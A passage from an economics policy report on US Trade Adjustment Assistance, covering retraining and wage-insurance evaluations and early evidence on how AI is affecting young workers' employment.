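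### From petition to classroom

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, and D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe how workers got help:

1. Someone petitioned the Labor Department for a group of workers, normally within a year of the layoff. Three workers could do this together, as could a union, the company or a state career centre.
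2. An investigator in Washington decided whether trade had caused the job losses. Imports might have cut the firm's sales, or the firm might have moved production abroad. From 2002, the suppliers and customers of such firms could also qualify. Investigators could subpoena company records and typically took up to 60 days.
3. If the petition succeeded, everyone who lost a job at that plant qualified, from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision. The state got a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers.
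4. Workers who wanted to train chose a course and regularly proved that they were enrolled.

The programme paid for up to three years of training, at a median cost of $7,500 a year between 2001 and 2016. People in training could also draw unemployment benefit for up to three years instead of the usual 26 weeks, with a median payment of about $15,000 a year. Some workers got a waiver that let them draw part of this benefit without training, and from 2002 some over-50s could instead take a new job and have their pay topped up.

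Workers could also claim 90 per cent of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving there. Stettner (2021) puts the limit at $1,250. These allowances made up less than 0.1 per cent of spending.

Companies filed 36 per cent of petitions and unions 13 per cent, so some employers helped their former staff seek assistance. Investigators approved company petitions 22 percentage points more often than those from state career centres, perhaps because companies could supply better evidence. But employers paid for none of the assistance and made no promises about it.

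People who lost their jobs in a later round of cuts at a certified plant could know before they left that they would qualify for assistance. Hyman excluded them from the study because firms might have dismissed more people knowing that the government would assist those workers.

Some American employers and unions negotiated their own schemes in the 1960s. Leibenluft (2026) writes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that these "automation funds" adapted faster than TAA. After early difficulties, the leaders of the fund at the meatpacker Armour learned to combine retraining with help to relocate. Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, thinks the funds reduced the harm of job losses but did not eliminate it.

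### Sixty years of changing access rules

TAA grew out of a bargain over national trade policy. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed help for workers hurt by imports in 1954, but a government commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy later took up the proposal and, as president, got it passed in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which also allowed deep tariff cuts.

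Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials interpreted this requirement so strictly that they approved none of the 26 applications they received before November 1969. Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance".

In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide on petitions. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, including a peak of nearly 700,000 in 1980. Congress then cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and his administration judged petitions more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied, possibly because many thought the programme had ended.

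Service workers could not qualify until 2009, when Congress also lengthened income support. About 280,000 people gained certification in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. The expansion was temporary, and narrower rules took effect in July 2021. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports that more than 40,000 workers in services and related groups lost eligibility. Another 23,000 in manufacturing lost it because the programme no longer covered firms that moved production to countries such as China.

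A termination clause took effect on 1 July 2022, and the department could no longer certify anyone. Workers it had already certified lost their entitlement if they were still in their jobs, including about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. With a signed social plan, they would at least have had an agreement to enforce.

By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for a decision. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor still could not accept or decide petitions. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which Democrats introduced in the House in March, would revive the programme, let a single worker file a petition and loosen the test for what caused the job losses. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues, would create "transition wages"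 for retraining as part of a wider reform of unemployment insurance.

### The early evaluations

The research firm Mathematica surveyed people who began receiving TAA in 1976 and compared them with others who drew only ordinary unemployment benefit. Its 1981 report concluded that the programme had done little to reduce recipients' losses. But TAA then mainly provided income, so the result is weak evidence about training.

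Congress shifted TAA's emphasis toward training in 1981 and again in 1988. Decker and Corson (1995), in *International Trade and Worker Displacement*, studied two national samples of participants, from just before and just after the 1988 change. They found that TAA was reaching the right people, who had lost their jobs for good and taken large pay cuts, but found no evidence that training raised earnings substantially in the first three years after workers claimed unemployment benefit. Workers who spent two of those years in training had only one left to benefit from it.

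Research on other programmes was no more encouraging about retraining. Leigh (1990), in *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?*, reviewed nine projects and programmes in the United States, Canada and Australia. Job-search help clearly improved earnings and employment at low cost, but there was no clear evidence that classroom or on-the-job training improved either. Leigh therefore recommended building support for displaced workers around job-search help.

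Later studies of TAA separated people who trained from people who only drew benefits. Leibenluft summarises a 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, which found no effect on employment for TAA recipients as a whole. It did find that training raised the chance of finding a job by 10 to 12 percentage points and cut earnings losses by 8 to 10 points. People who trained may have been more motivated or had better prospects, which would inflate these figures.

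### The 2012 comparison

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched people who joined TAA under the 2002 rules with similar people who were claiming unemployment benefit but could not get TAA, and followed both groups for four years. Their study, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, is the Labor Department's most widely cited evaluation of the program.

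In the first two years participants did much worse, mainly because many were on courses. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up. How nearly depends on the comparison group, and D'Amico and Schochet report results for two:

| Participants compared with | Weeks worked in year 4 | Earnings in year 4 | Extra pay needed each year from year 5 until retirement to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched claimants | About the same | $3,300 less | $2,124 |
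| Matched claimants who used up their benefit | About 3 weeks more | About the same | $757 |

Many people in the first group found work quickly, so they probably had better prospects than TAA participants. Everyone in the second group had failed to find work before their benefit ran out, so their prospects were probably worse. The true effect likely lies between the two estimates.

Participants also received more in benefits, but not enough to make up for the pay they missed. After adding the cost of government services, the evaluators estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. This figure excludes any help TAA gave in getting trade deals through Congress. D'Amico and Schochet thought even a modest contribution there would outweigh the cost, which may justify the spending but would not raise the trainees' earnings.

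The $53,802 net cost reflects more than training. More than 90 per cent of participants drew the extended income support, but only about half got TAA-funded training. Those who drew income support without training were still behind in the fourth year, as were older participants. Trainees did better, and in the last three months of the study their employment rate was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of the claimants who had used up their benefit.

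### Lenient and strict investigators

Some investigators approved many more petitions than others who handled cases from the same industry, and supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload. Similar groups of workers could therefore have different chances of getting help, depending on which investigator was free. Hyman used these differences to avoid comparing people who had chosen to join the program with people who had not.

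Hyman linked petitions to payroll records from 24 states and Washington, D.C., which made it possible to follow about 300,000 displaced workers between 1990 and 2011. The leniency of the investigator in each case was:

leniency = (other petitions approved by the investigator) / (all other petitions the investigator decided)

The measure leaves out the worker's own petition so that the petition's result cannot affect it. Supervisors sometimes assigned cases from industries the investigators knew, so Hyman also adjusted for industry and for how specialised each investigator was. After these adjustments, leniency was almost unrelated to workers' earnings before the layoff or to their other characteristics.

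As in the Austrian study, the estimated gain from approval is the difference in later earnings divided by the difference in approval rates. An investigator who was 10 points more lenient raised a petition's chance of approval by about 6 points. Suppose two investigators differ in leniency by 20 points, so their approval rates for similar cases differ by 12 points. If workers whose petitions go to the more lenient investigator earn an average of $6,000 more over ten years, the estimated gain is $6,000 / 0.12, or $50,000.

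Hyman found that workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About two thirds of the gain came from working more, an extra 0.64 quarters a year from the second year to the tenth, and the rest came from higher pay.

The $50,000 gain is surprisingly large for workers who had earned an average of $26,880 a year. It is also the effect of approval, and Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 per cent of approved workers used the programme. If only they gained, the benefit to each would be between $111,000 and $200,000, or four to seven years of their old pay. A gain this size is hard to believe, so the $50,000 may itself be too high, though Hyman sees low take-up as a reason to think that the study understates what training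 did for participants. The study's other headline estimate, an average of $10,256 a year from the second year to the tenth, would add up to even more, about $92,000.

Hyman also calculated the programme's rate of return, the interest rate at which the later gains would equal the costs. The return depends on how much economic activity the government discourages by raising taxes to fund the programme. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the return is 9.1 per cent a year. At 50 cents it is 4 per cent, and at 75 cents it is zero. The extra tax on the workers' higher earnings did not cover what the government spent.

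For the workers, the return was 49.5 per cent a year, because their only cost was lost pay. If that is right, it is odd, as it was in Austria, that so few of them trained. D'Amico and Schochet found that those eligible for TAA were older and less educated than other jobseekers, and had usually held their jobs for a long time. Some may have thought they had too few working years left to benefit, or been too upset to plan a new career within weeks of losing the old one.

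### Why the two studies disagree

The 2012 evaluation compared people who joined TAA with people who could not, matched on recorded characteristics. Workers who expected to find a job soon had little reason to join, so the participants probably included many with poor prospects, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing approved groups with rejected groups, whether or not their members used the programme.

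Participants in the 2012 study also lost their jobs at a bad time, shortly before the Great Recession (mostly in 2005 and 2006, according to Hyman). Many in the comparison group went back to work while employers were still hiring, but trainees finished their courses in the middle of the slump. Hyman's data cover about two decades, so the recession affects the result less.

The length of the follow-up explains less of the difference between the studies than it seems to. Four years is a short time to judge a two-year course, but the gains in Hyman's study were largest soon after training. So the approved workers were already well ahead at about the point when the 2012 participants were only catching up. The remaining difference must come from the recession, the choice of comparison group or the kinds of workers studied.

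Hyman's estimate describes workers whose petitions some investigators would have approved and others denied. It is not direct evidence about workers whose petitions every investigator would have approved, although Hyman found no significant difference between industries with more and less exposure to trade. The sample leaves out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year, so the $50,000 worker in the earlier examples is at the top of the range that the study covers. The sample best represents stand-alone factories in rural areas, and it leaves out Michigan and Ohio because their records were not available.

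Hyman's method accounts better for workers' choice to join, so TAA more likely raised earnings than lowered them. The size of the gain is much less certain. Half the estimated gain would still be $25,000 per approved worker, a third of the $75,000 loss in the earlier example, though the worker in that example earned about twice as much.

### Why the gains faded

By the tenth year, workers approved for TAA were earning the same as those rejected. Hyman thinks the skills trainees learned went out of date. About 62 per cent of trainees took occupational courses, typically shorter than a college degree, and TAA did not measurably raise their level of formal education. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common occupations they trained for included office clerk, computer operator and transcribing-machine operator. Some employers who needed transcribers in 2003 might not have needed them by 2013.

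Some trainees went back to declining industries. Workers from men's clothing factories frequently trained as sewing-machine operators, while former aircraft workers often became air-conditioning mechanics or medical assistants.

The gains did not fade in states where TAA courses lasted longer than the median. This fits the idea that longer courses teach more durable skills, but those states may also have had better colleges or more jobs. D'Amico and Schochet found that course length did not seem to matter, though they measured this over only four years and did not claim to have isolated its effect. Trainees who started sooner did better in their data, which is consistent with early training being more effective but could also mean that the most organised people enrolled first.

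Another explanation is that the rejected workers caught up. In Austria, the steel trainees' advantage in days worked also shrank as more of the other workers found jobs. Hyman found that the gains in employment and earnings faded together, as they would if training mainly brought people back to work sooner. If so, the skills may not have lost any value, and the $50,000 would still be a gain, but a longer course would not necessarily extend it.

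### Training people to leave

The gains in Hyman's study were almost twice as large for workers who lost their jobs in counties with above-median unemployment. In those counties, approval made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. These results are more encouraging than the evidence from Britain's coal closures, which suggested that retraining does little for workers in areas that have lost their main source of work.

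People who moved account for most of the overall gain in earnings. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result, because people choose whether to move, and those who do may have better offers or fewer ties. Hyman also could not see jobs in states outside the data, so someone who found work there would appear unemployed.

The relocation allowance can't have caused many of these moves, since hardly any of the money was spent on it. Training may have made moving worthwhile by qualifying people for jobs elsewhere. A larger allowance might have helped more of them move, but moving does little for the town they leave.

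### How few it reached

TAA covered too few workers to do much about trade-related job losses overall, even if it worked well for the people it approved. Leibenluft cites an estimate by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs, mostly in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

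The 2 million is a total over several years and the other figures are annual, so comparing them directly overstates the gap. If the losses were spread evenly over ten years, they came to 200,000 a year. The number of workers covered would then be about two thirds of that, and the number entering training less than a quarter. TAA also covered jobs lost to trade with other countries, so it must have reached an even smaller share of workers hurt by Chinese imports. Even if training was worth $50,000 to each participant, the average gain per displaced worker would have been less than $12,500.

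Workers could miss out on help because nobody filed a petition for their plant or because the investigator rejected it. If a petition succeeded, they still had to hear about the programme, and about half of those eligible never received any significant help. Under the 2002 rules, they also had to enrol in training within 8 or 16 weeks to keep their income support, unless they got a waiver. Congress set the deadline to get people into training quickly, but some administrators thought it rushed them into poor choices.

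Leibenluft argues that officials put too much effort into excluding people who had lost their jobs for reasons other than trade. Some workers waited months or years after being laid off to get help. A programme for people displaced by AI would have the same problem if it required proof of cause, since employers' layoff notices have so far been a poor guide to whether AI caused the layoffs. Leibenluft would rather raise support for all displaced workers, with extra help that starts automatically for people in high-risk occupations. This would pay for some people who would have managed without help, but it would reduce the delay.

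### Training for a particular industry

TAA left workers to choose a course, often without knowing whether employers in that field were hiring. Only 37 per cent of those who took TAA-funded training found work in the field they had trained for, according to D'Amico and Schochet. This group did better than the other trainees, though they might have done well anyway.

Sectoral training tries to solve this by starting with employers. A provider picks a local industry with unfilled jobs and room for promotion, and designs the course with firms that expect to hire. Participants learn the occupation and general workplace skills, and get help finding a job and handling practical problems that might make them drop out. The courses are usually shorter than a college degree but intensive, so they cost a lot per person.

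Randomised trials have found that sectoral training programmes produce large and lasting gains. The trials offer places by lottery, so motivated applicants are equally common among those who get a place and those who do not. This makes the evidence stronger than that from any evaluation of TAA. Leibenluft recommends sectoral training as a model for helping workers displaced by AI.

The trials are better evidence about people trying to get into good jobs than about people who have lost them, because they mostly enrolled low-wage workers, whereas workers eligible for TAA had typically lost relatively well-paid jobs. A course that moves someone from a $25,000 job to a $33,000 one would raise their pay by almost a third, but it would not help the worker in the earlier example, who can already get $40,000 without it. To recover the old salary, that worker needs a course that leads to a $50,000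 job, and would have to compete for that job with people who already have experience in the industry.

Older workers have less time to recover the pay they give up to train. A worker who gives up $40,000 and then earns $5,000 more a year needs eight years to break even, and a 58-year-old may retire before then. Screening may also limit who benefits, because many of the programmes in the trials chose applicants they expected to finish the course and suit the employers. A public programme for everyone who loses a job at a closing plant could not be so selective.

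## Wage insurance

Because the benefits of retraining come slowly, starting in 2002 Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) let workers aged 50 and over choose wage insurance instead, which temporarily supplemented their pay if their new job paid less than their old one. A permanent version with easier rules replaced the initial pilot in 2009. More than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each between 2009 and 2021.

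### What the worker receives

For someone who used to earn w₀ a year and now earns w, yearly income while the payments last is:

income = w + 0.5 × (w₀ − w), if w is less than w₀

A worker whose new job pays at least as much as the old one gets nothing. Under the permanent scheme, a worker could receive at most $10,000 over two years, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Until 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000. The job had to be full-time, or at least 20 hours a week alongside approved training. The two years began when the worker found a job or used up ordinary unemployment benefit (usually after 26 weeks), whichever came first, so a search that outlasted the benefit left less time to collect payments.

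The table applies these rules to the worker who lost a $50,000 job.

| New job | Time out of work | Payment per year | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 6 months | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | 6 months | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | 12 months | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| $30,000 | 6 months | $10,000 | $10,000, as the cap applies after one year |

The second row is the case used throughout. The $10,000 in wage insurance replaces 13 per cent of that worker's $75,000 loss. It covers none of the pay missed during the job search, and it stops after two years, though the pay gap continues.

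The payment raises earnings only if it gets the worker into a job sooner. Economists expect this to happen for two reasons. With the payment, a $40,000 offer is worth $45,000 a year for two years, so workers are more willing to accept it. Because offers are worth more, workers also have reason to search harder. But they may settle for a poor job and be stuck in it when the payments end.

### The comparison at age 50

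Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used a regression discontinuity to test which effect is larger, comparing people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Both groups could get TAA's training and extended unemployment benefit, but only the older group could choose wage insurance as soon as they were laid off.

The researchers linked TAA petitions dated from May 2009 onwards to payroll records from 24 states and Washington, D.C., which gave them 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. All the workers had earned steadily two years before the layoff, lost their jobs by the end of 2013, and then spent at least one full quarter out of work. Many eligible people had never heard of the scheme, so the main analysis covers only about half of the approved petitions, those where a statistical model predicted that relatively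 many workers would use it.

Someone laid off at 49 could turn 50 while still searching and then qualify for wage insurance, so Hyman and colleagues left out people up to 18 months short of the cut-off. American disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and people who draw it tend to stop working, so a simple comparison of workers on either side of 50 would mix this effect with that of wage insurance. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, who faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. Subtracting their change at 50 from the change among approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance.

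| Two years after the job loss | Change at 50, approved workers | Change at 50, rejected workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Over the first two years, eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points. The gain then shrank to close to zero by the end of the fourth year. Eligible workers' first spell without a job was about three months shorter, and over four years they spent almost four fewer months out of work.

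They also earned $18,260 more over the four years, not counting the payments. Workers just too young for the scheme earned $68,630, so the gain was 27 per cent. About two thirds of it came from more time in work, and the rest came from higher pay among those with jobs, mostly in the fourth year.

### How far to trust the $18,260

About half of the effect in the table comes from the drop among rejected workers, so the result depends on whether that drop fairly measures the effect of disability insurance on approved workers. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), shows a gain of about $10,000 for approved workers alone. Hyman and colleagues support the larger figure with a test at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at 55 by about as much as rejected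 workers' had at 50. This makes the correction credible but does not prove that its size is right. The estimate varied between about $12,000 and $22,000 when the sample included more or fewer firms, chosen by how many of their workers the model predicted would use the scheme.

Even if every eligible worker had drawn the average payment of $5,600, earnings would have risen by more than three dollars for each dollar paid. Eligibility can also help people who never draw the money, since someone who searches harder may find a job that pays too much to qualify. Workers under 50 who wanted TAA's extended benefit had to train, which kept many of them out of work for a year or more. Some of the $18,260 gain may therefore reflect the earnings these younger workers lost while training. However, when the researchers varied the generosity of unemployment benefit in a model of job search, the results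 suggested that the gain did not depend on what else TAA offered.

Wage insurance would probably shorten the $50,000 worker's time out of work by less than it did for people in the study. Those just under age 50 were out of work for about a year and a half on average, and eligibility cut that by roughly a sixth, or three months. A sixth of the worker's six months is one month, worth $3,300. If the worker instead returned to work the full three months sooner, the gain would be $10,000. With the $10,000 payment, wage insurance would make up between $13,300 and $20,000 of the $75,000 loss, minus any unemployment benefit the worker no longer drew.

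### How a payment can cover its own cost

Hyman and colleagues judged the scheme by its marginal value of public funds, which is what a benefit is worth to the people who receive it divided by what it costs the government after savings:

value per dollar = (worth to workers) / (payments + administration − benefit saved − extra tax)

People who return to work sooner draw less unemployment benefit and pay more tax. The researchers found that these savings exceeded the scheme's cost, even under cautious assumptions.

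As a rough calculation, suppose every eligible worker draws $5,600, which overstates the cost because many draw nothing. Paying TAA's extended benefit for three fewer months saves $3,750, at the median of $15,000 a year. If the government also collects 20 per cent of the extra $18,260 in earnings as tax, it gains another $3,650, and the total of $7,400 comfortably covers the payment. If earnings rise by only $10,000, savings and tax come to $5,750, which barely covers the payment and may not cover administration.

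The researchers' calculation leaves out effects on people outside the scheme. It assumes that employers offer the same wages as before and that nobody else loses a vacancy to an insured worker. These assumptions are reasonable for a programme that covered fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new unemployment claims, but would be less so for a national scheme. In the example, if a quarter of the gain came from insured workers taking jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, the government would lose its surplus.

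### Wage insurance or training?

The four-year follow-up may make wage insurance look better than it is, because training lowers workers' earnings at first and helps them later. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) followed workers in Virginia for up to six years. It compared 1,003 people laid off at ages 50 to 54 with 1,027 laid off at 45 to 49. All of them had lost their jobs to trade and received some federal help. About 30 per cent of the older group drew wage insurance, compared with 5 per cent of the younger group, some of whom turned 50 in time to qualify. Most of the younger group took training.

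For three years the older group was more likely to be in work, and earned slightly more only because more of them had jobs. After that their employment was the same or slightly lower, and their earnings stayed below the younger group's. Pay and employment fall with age anyway, so comparing whole age bands makes wage insurance look worse than it is. The later study avoids this by comparing people near the age cut-off.

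Hyman's earlier study of TAA found that approval for its benefits, mainly training, raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. If wage insurance leads to similar long-run earnings, it may be worth nearly as much, and it gets people back to work without two years of training. This comparison is indirect, and the $50,000 is an average over all ages, while training generally does less for older workers. The Virginia study therefore supports letting people over 50 choose between wage insurance and training, but provides little evidence for replacing training for everyone else.

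### Canada and Germany

Two other countries tried wage insurance for displaced workers, with much weaker results. The payments below are for a worker whose wage falls from $50,000 to $40,000, before any limits.

| Scheme | Share of the pay gap | Two-year payment | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 2009 | 50% | $10,000 | Large gains in employment and earnings |
| Canada, Earnings Supplement Project | 75% | $15,000 | Modest |
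| Germany, *Entgeltsicherung* | 50%, then 30% | $8,000 | Too imprecise to tell, or close to zero |

The Canadian trial offered the supplement to a random sample of workers in five cities, which should make it the most reliable of the three. But it was small, and few people used the offer because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In a follow-up survey, most of those who did not receive the supplement had not found a suitable job in time. The American pilot had the same time limit and attracted few people until the government dropped the limit.

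Germany's scheme was for workers aged 50 or over. In an experiment, researchers told some eligible workers about it. More people knew about the scheme as a result, but hardly any more used it, so the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to be useful. Earlier German studies compared workers before and after the scheme began and found almost no effect. Workers had to apply before they started the new job, approval was hard to get for jobs without a collective agreement, and placement agencies took little interest in programmes for older workers.

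These results raise concerns about how wage insurance is administered more than about the idea itself. A payment cannot change how people search for work if they don't know about it or miss the deadline. The most useful time to explain it is during the notice period, and a social plan could require the employer to do so.

A different Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, did nearly as well as the American one. It paid lone parents on welfare half the gap between their earnings and a fixed target if they found full-time work within a year. Employment and earnings rose, and the programme covered its costs. But its participants were trying to enter steady work, whereas displaced workers have lost it.

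### Objections

Critics worry that wage insurance pushes people into bad jobs. A worker who accepts $38,000 instead of $40,000 loses only $1,000 a year while the insurance covers half the difference, but $2,000 a year once the payments end. The American data show no sign that eligible workers took worse jobs. In their first full quarter back at work, they earned $338 more than ineligible workers. That difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 11 per cent. Their first jobs also lasted about three months longer and were at firms of similar age and size.

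This is probably because job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. Eligible workers may have accepted offers they would otherwise have refused, but they did so before their prospects declined. In the same data, nearly 70 per cent of workers changed industry within four years, whether or not they were eligible, so the payment does not seem to have helped people move into growing industries in the way supporters had hoped.

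The objection that the money ends up with low-paying employers is harder to answer. If an employer knows that the government will cover half of any pay cut, it can offer less and still fill the job. This was unlikely in the American scheme, because employers did not know who was eligible and took no part in the payments, and the insured were a tiny share of applicants. In a national scheme, a firm hiring from a large local layoff could assume that most applicants were insured. The two-year limit on payments would restrain the firm, since workers would bear the full pay cut afterward. Nobody has tested how much of the money employers would keep.

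The most serious objection to wage insurance as a response to AI is that it pays nothing to people who can't find a job. It can work in a weak labour market, since Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in counties with high and low unemployment, and many of the layoffs they studied came soon after the Great Recession. But although eligibility helped people return to work sooner, it did not measurably raise the share who found a new job within four years, which was about 80 per cent among workers just under 50. If AI removed work from many occupations at once, more people would fail to find a new job and so would get nothing from wage insurance.

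### Would it work for younger workers?

Hyman and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race or education, but they compared workers around the age of 50, so they could not test the effect on people of 30. Younger workers usually find jobs faster, so the payment could shorten their unemployment by less, and more of the money would go to people who would have taken the same job anyway. They also have more years in which to benefit from training, which makes a quick return to lower-paid work less worthwhile for them. But a young worker might use the payment to accept a lower starting wage in an occupation with better prospects, which people of 50 did not do. The results of the Self-Sufficiency Project are somewhat encouraging for younger workers, since it studied lone parents, who are mostly well under 50.

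The formula also requires an old wage (w₀), so wage insurance pays nothing to a graduate who never gets a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors.

### Proposals to extend it

Private insurers don't fill the gap because the people keenest to buy cover would be those who already suspect they will lose their jobs, which would make the policies too expensive for everyone else. Economists have therefore proposed public schemes since the 1980s, and Robert Litan has written several of them. In 2005, Brainard, Warren and Litan argued in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* for a federal programme that would protect workers from structural change of any kind, not just trade. In 2026, the Brookings Institution published Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

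Other proposals make wage insurance part of a wider response. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist American think tank, recommends it for workers above a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes wage insurance, retraining and longer unemployment benefit for people displaced by AI. Marinescu accepts that these would not be enough if jobs became scarce across the economy, so the plan also includes a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if joblessness lasted.

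Limiting wage insurance to AI layoffs would bring back TAA's problem of proving what caused each job loss. Dropping that condition would not be very expensive at today's rate of layoffs. About 1.1 million American workers with at least three years in the job are laid off each year, and the latest displacement survey suggests that roughly a third later return to work at lower pay. If each of them received the $5,600 that TAA paid on average, the program would cost about $2 billion a year before any savings, more than twice what TAA spent on all its benefits in the years after the Great Recession. Including workers with less than three years in the job would cost more and be the hardest to justify, since they usually have the least to lose.

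## How AI displacement differs from earlier shocks

The $2 billion estimate for national wage insurance is based on layoffs continuing at today's rate. By late 2026 AI had not visibly raised that rate across the economy. The strongest sign of an effect is that fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

### What payrolls and registers show

The best-known American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and tracks employment by age after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

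*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), an update to earlier work, uses data to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay had changed much less than employment.

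The evidence that AI caused the gap is mixed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out. But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe the figures as a pattern, not an estimate of AI's effect.

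In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect of AI chatbots on Danish workers' earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups. Their 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, adds that employers reorganised tasks and that some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

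The two studies' findings differ for young workers, because the Danish result also holds for early-career jobs. Timing may explain part of this. The Danish estimates stop two years after ChatGPT's release, and since then the American gap has kept growing and AI has improved a great deal. A survey of people in work also misses those who were never hired, although the workplace comparison should pick up some of the missing hours.

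Other American studies also have mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites two of them. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI up to 2024. Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may predate the release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, concludes that it is too early to claim harm to any particular group. The evidence against mass layoffs so far is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the fall in young people's employment.

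### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can answer routine questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarters are the only ones since 2009 in which headcount was lower than a year earlier.

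The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has grown. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation, though other causes specific to call centres, such as firms taking work back in house, remain possible.

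The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still expanding. The industry does more than answer phones, so it can grow even if AI displaces call-centre workers.

A fall of 5.3 per cent in under three years is about 2 per cent a year. Call centres lose far more staff than that through ordinary turnover, so the industry as a whole could have shrunk this much without laying anyone off. But people who leave usually do not do well. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product) or software and data work, where their median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

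### Fewer hires and no layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. Simple arithmetic shows why a small decline in an occupation can hit new entrants hard. The number of people firms hire each year, as a share of the workforce, is:

h = q + g

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers hire fewer people than leave. If 10 per cent of workers leave each year, employers in an occupation of 1,000 people hire 100 when the number of jobs is stable. They hire 80, a fifth fewer, if the occupation shrinks by 2 per cent a year, 50 if it shrinks by 5 per cent, and nobody if it shrinks by 10 per cent.

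People aged 22 to 25 are mostly recent hires, so any slowdown in hiring affects them first. This is a reason for caution about the Stanford result, because a hiring slowdown not caused by AI would produce the same age pattern.

None of the schemes in the earlier sections does much for someone who was never hired. Notice periods, short-time work and social plans are for people who already have jobs. Sweden's study grant requires several years of work, and no-layoff agreements can make the problem worse, as Volkswagen's did for its trainees.

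*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies finding that people who enter the labour market during a recession can earn less for years. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) cites surveys in which 55 per cent of business leaders and 68 per cent of investors expected less entry-level hiring. Paid apprenticeships would reach young people directly, because they create a first job instead of replacing a lost one.

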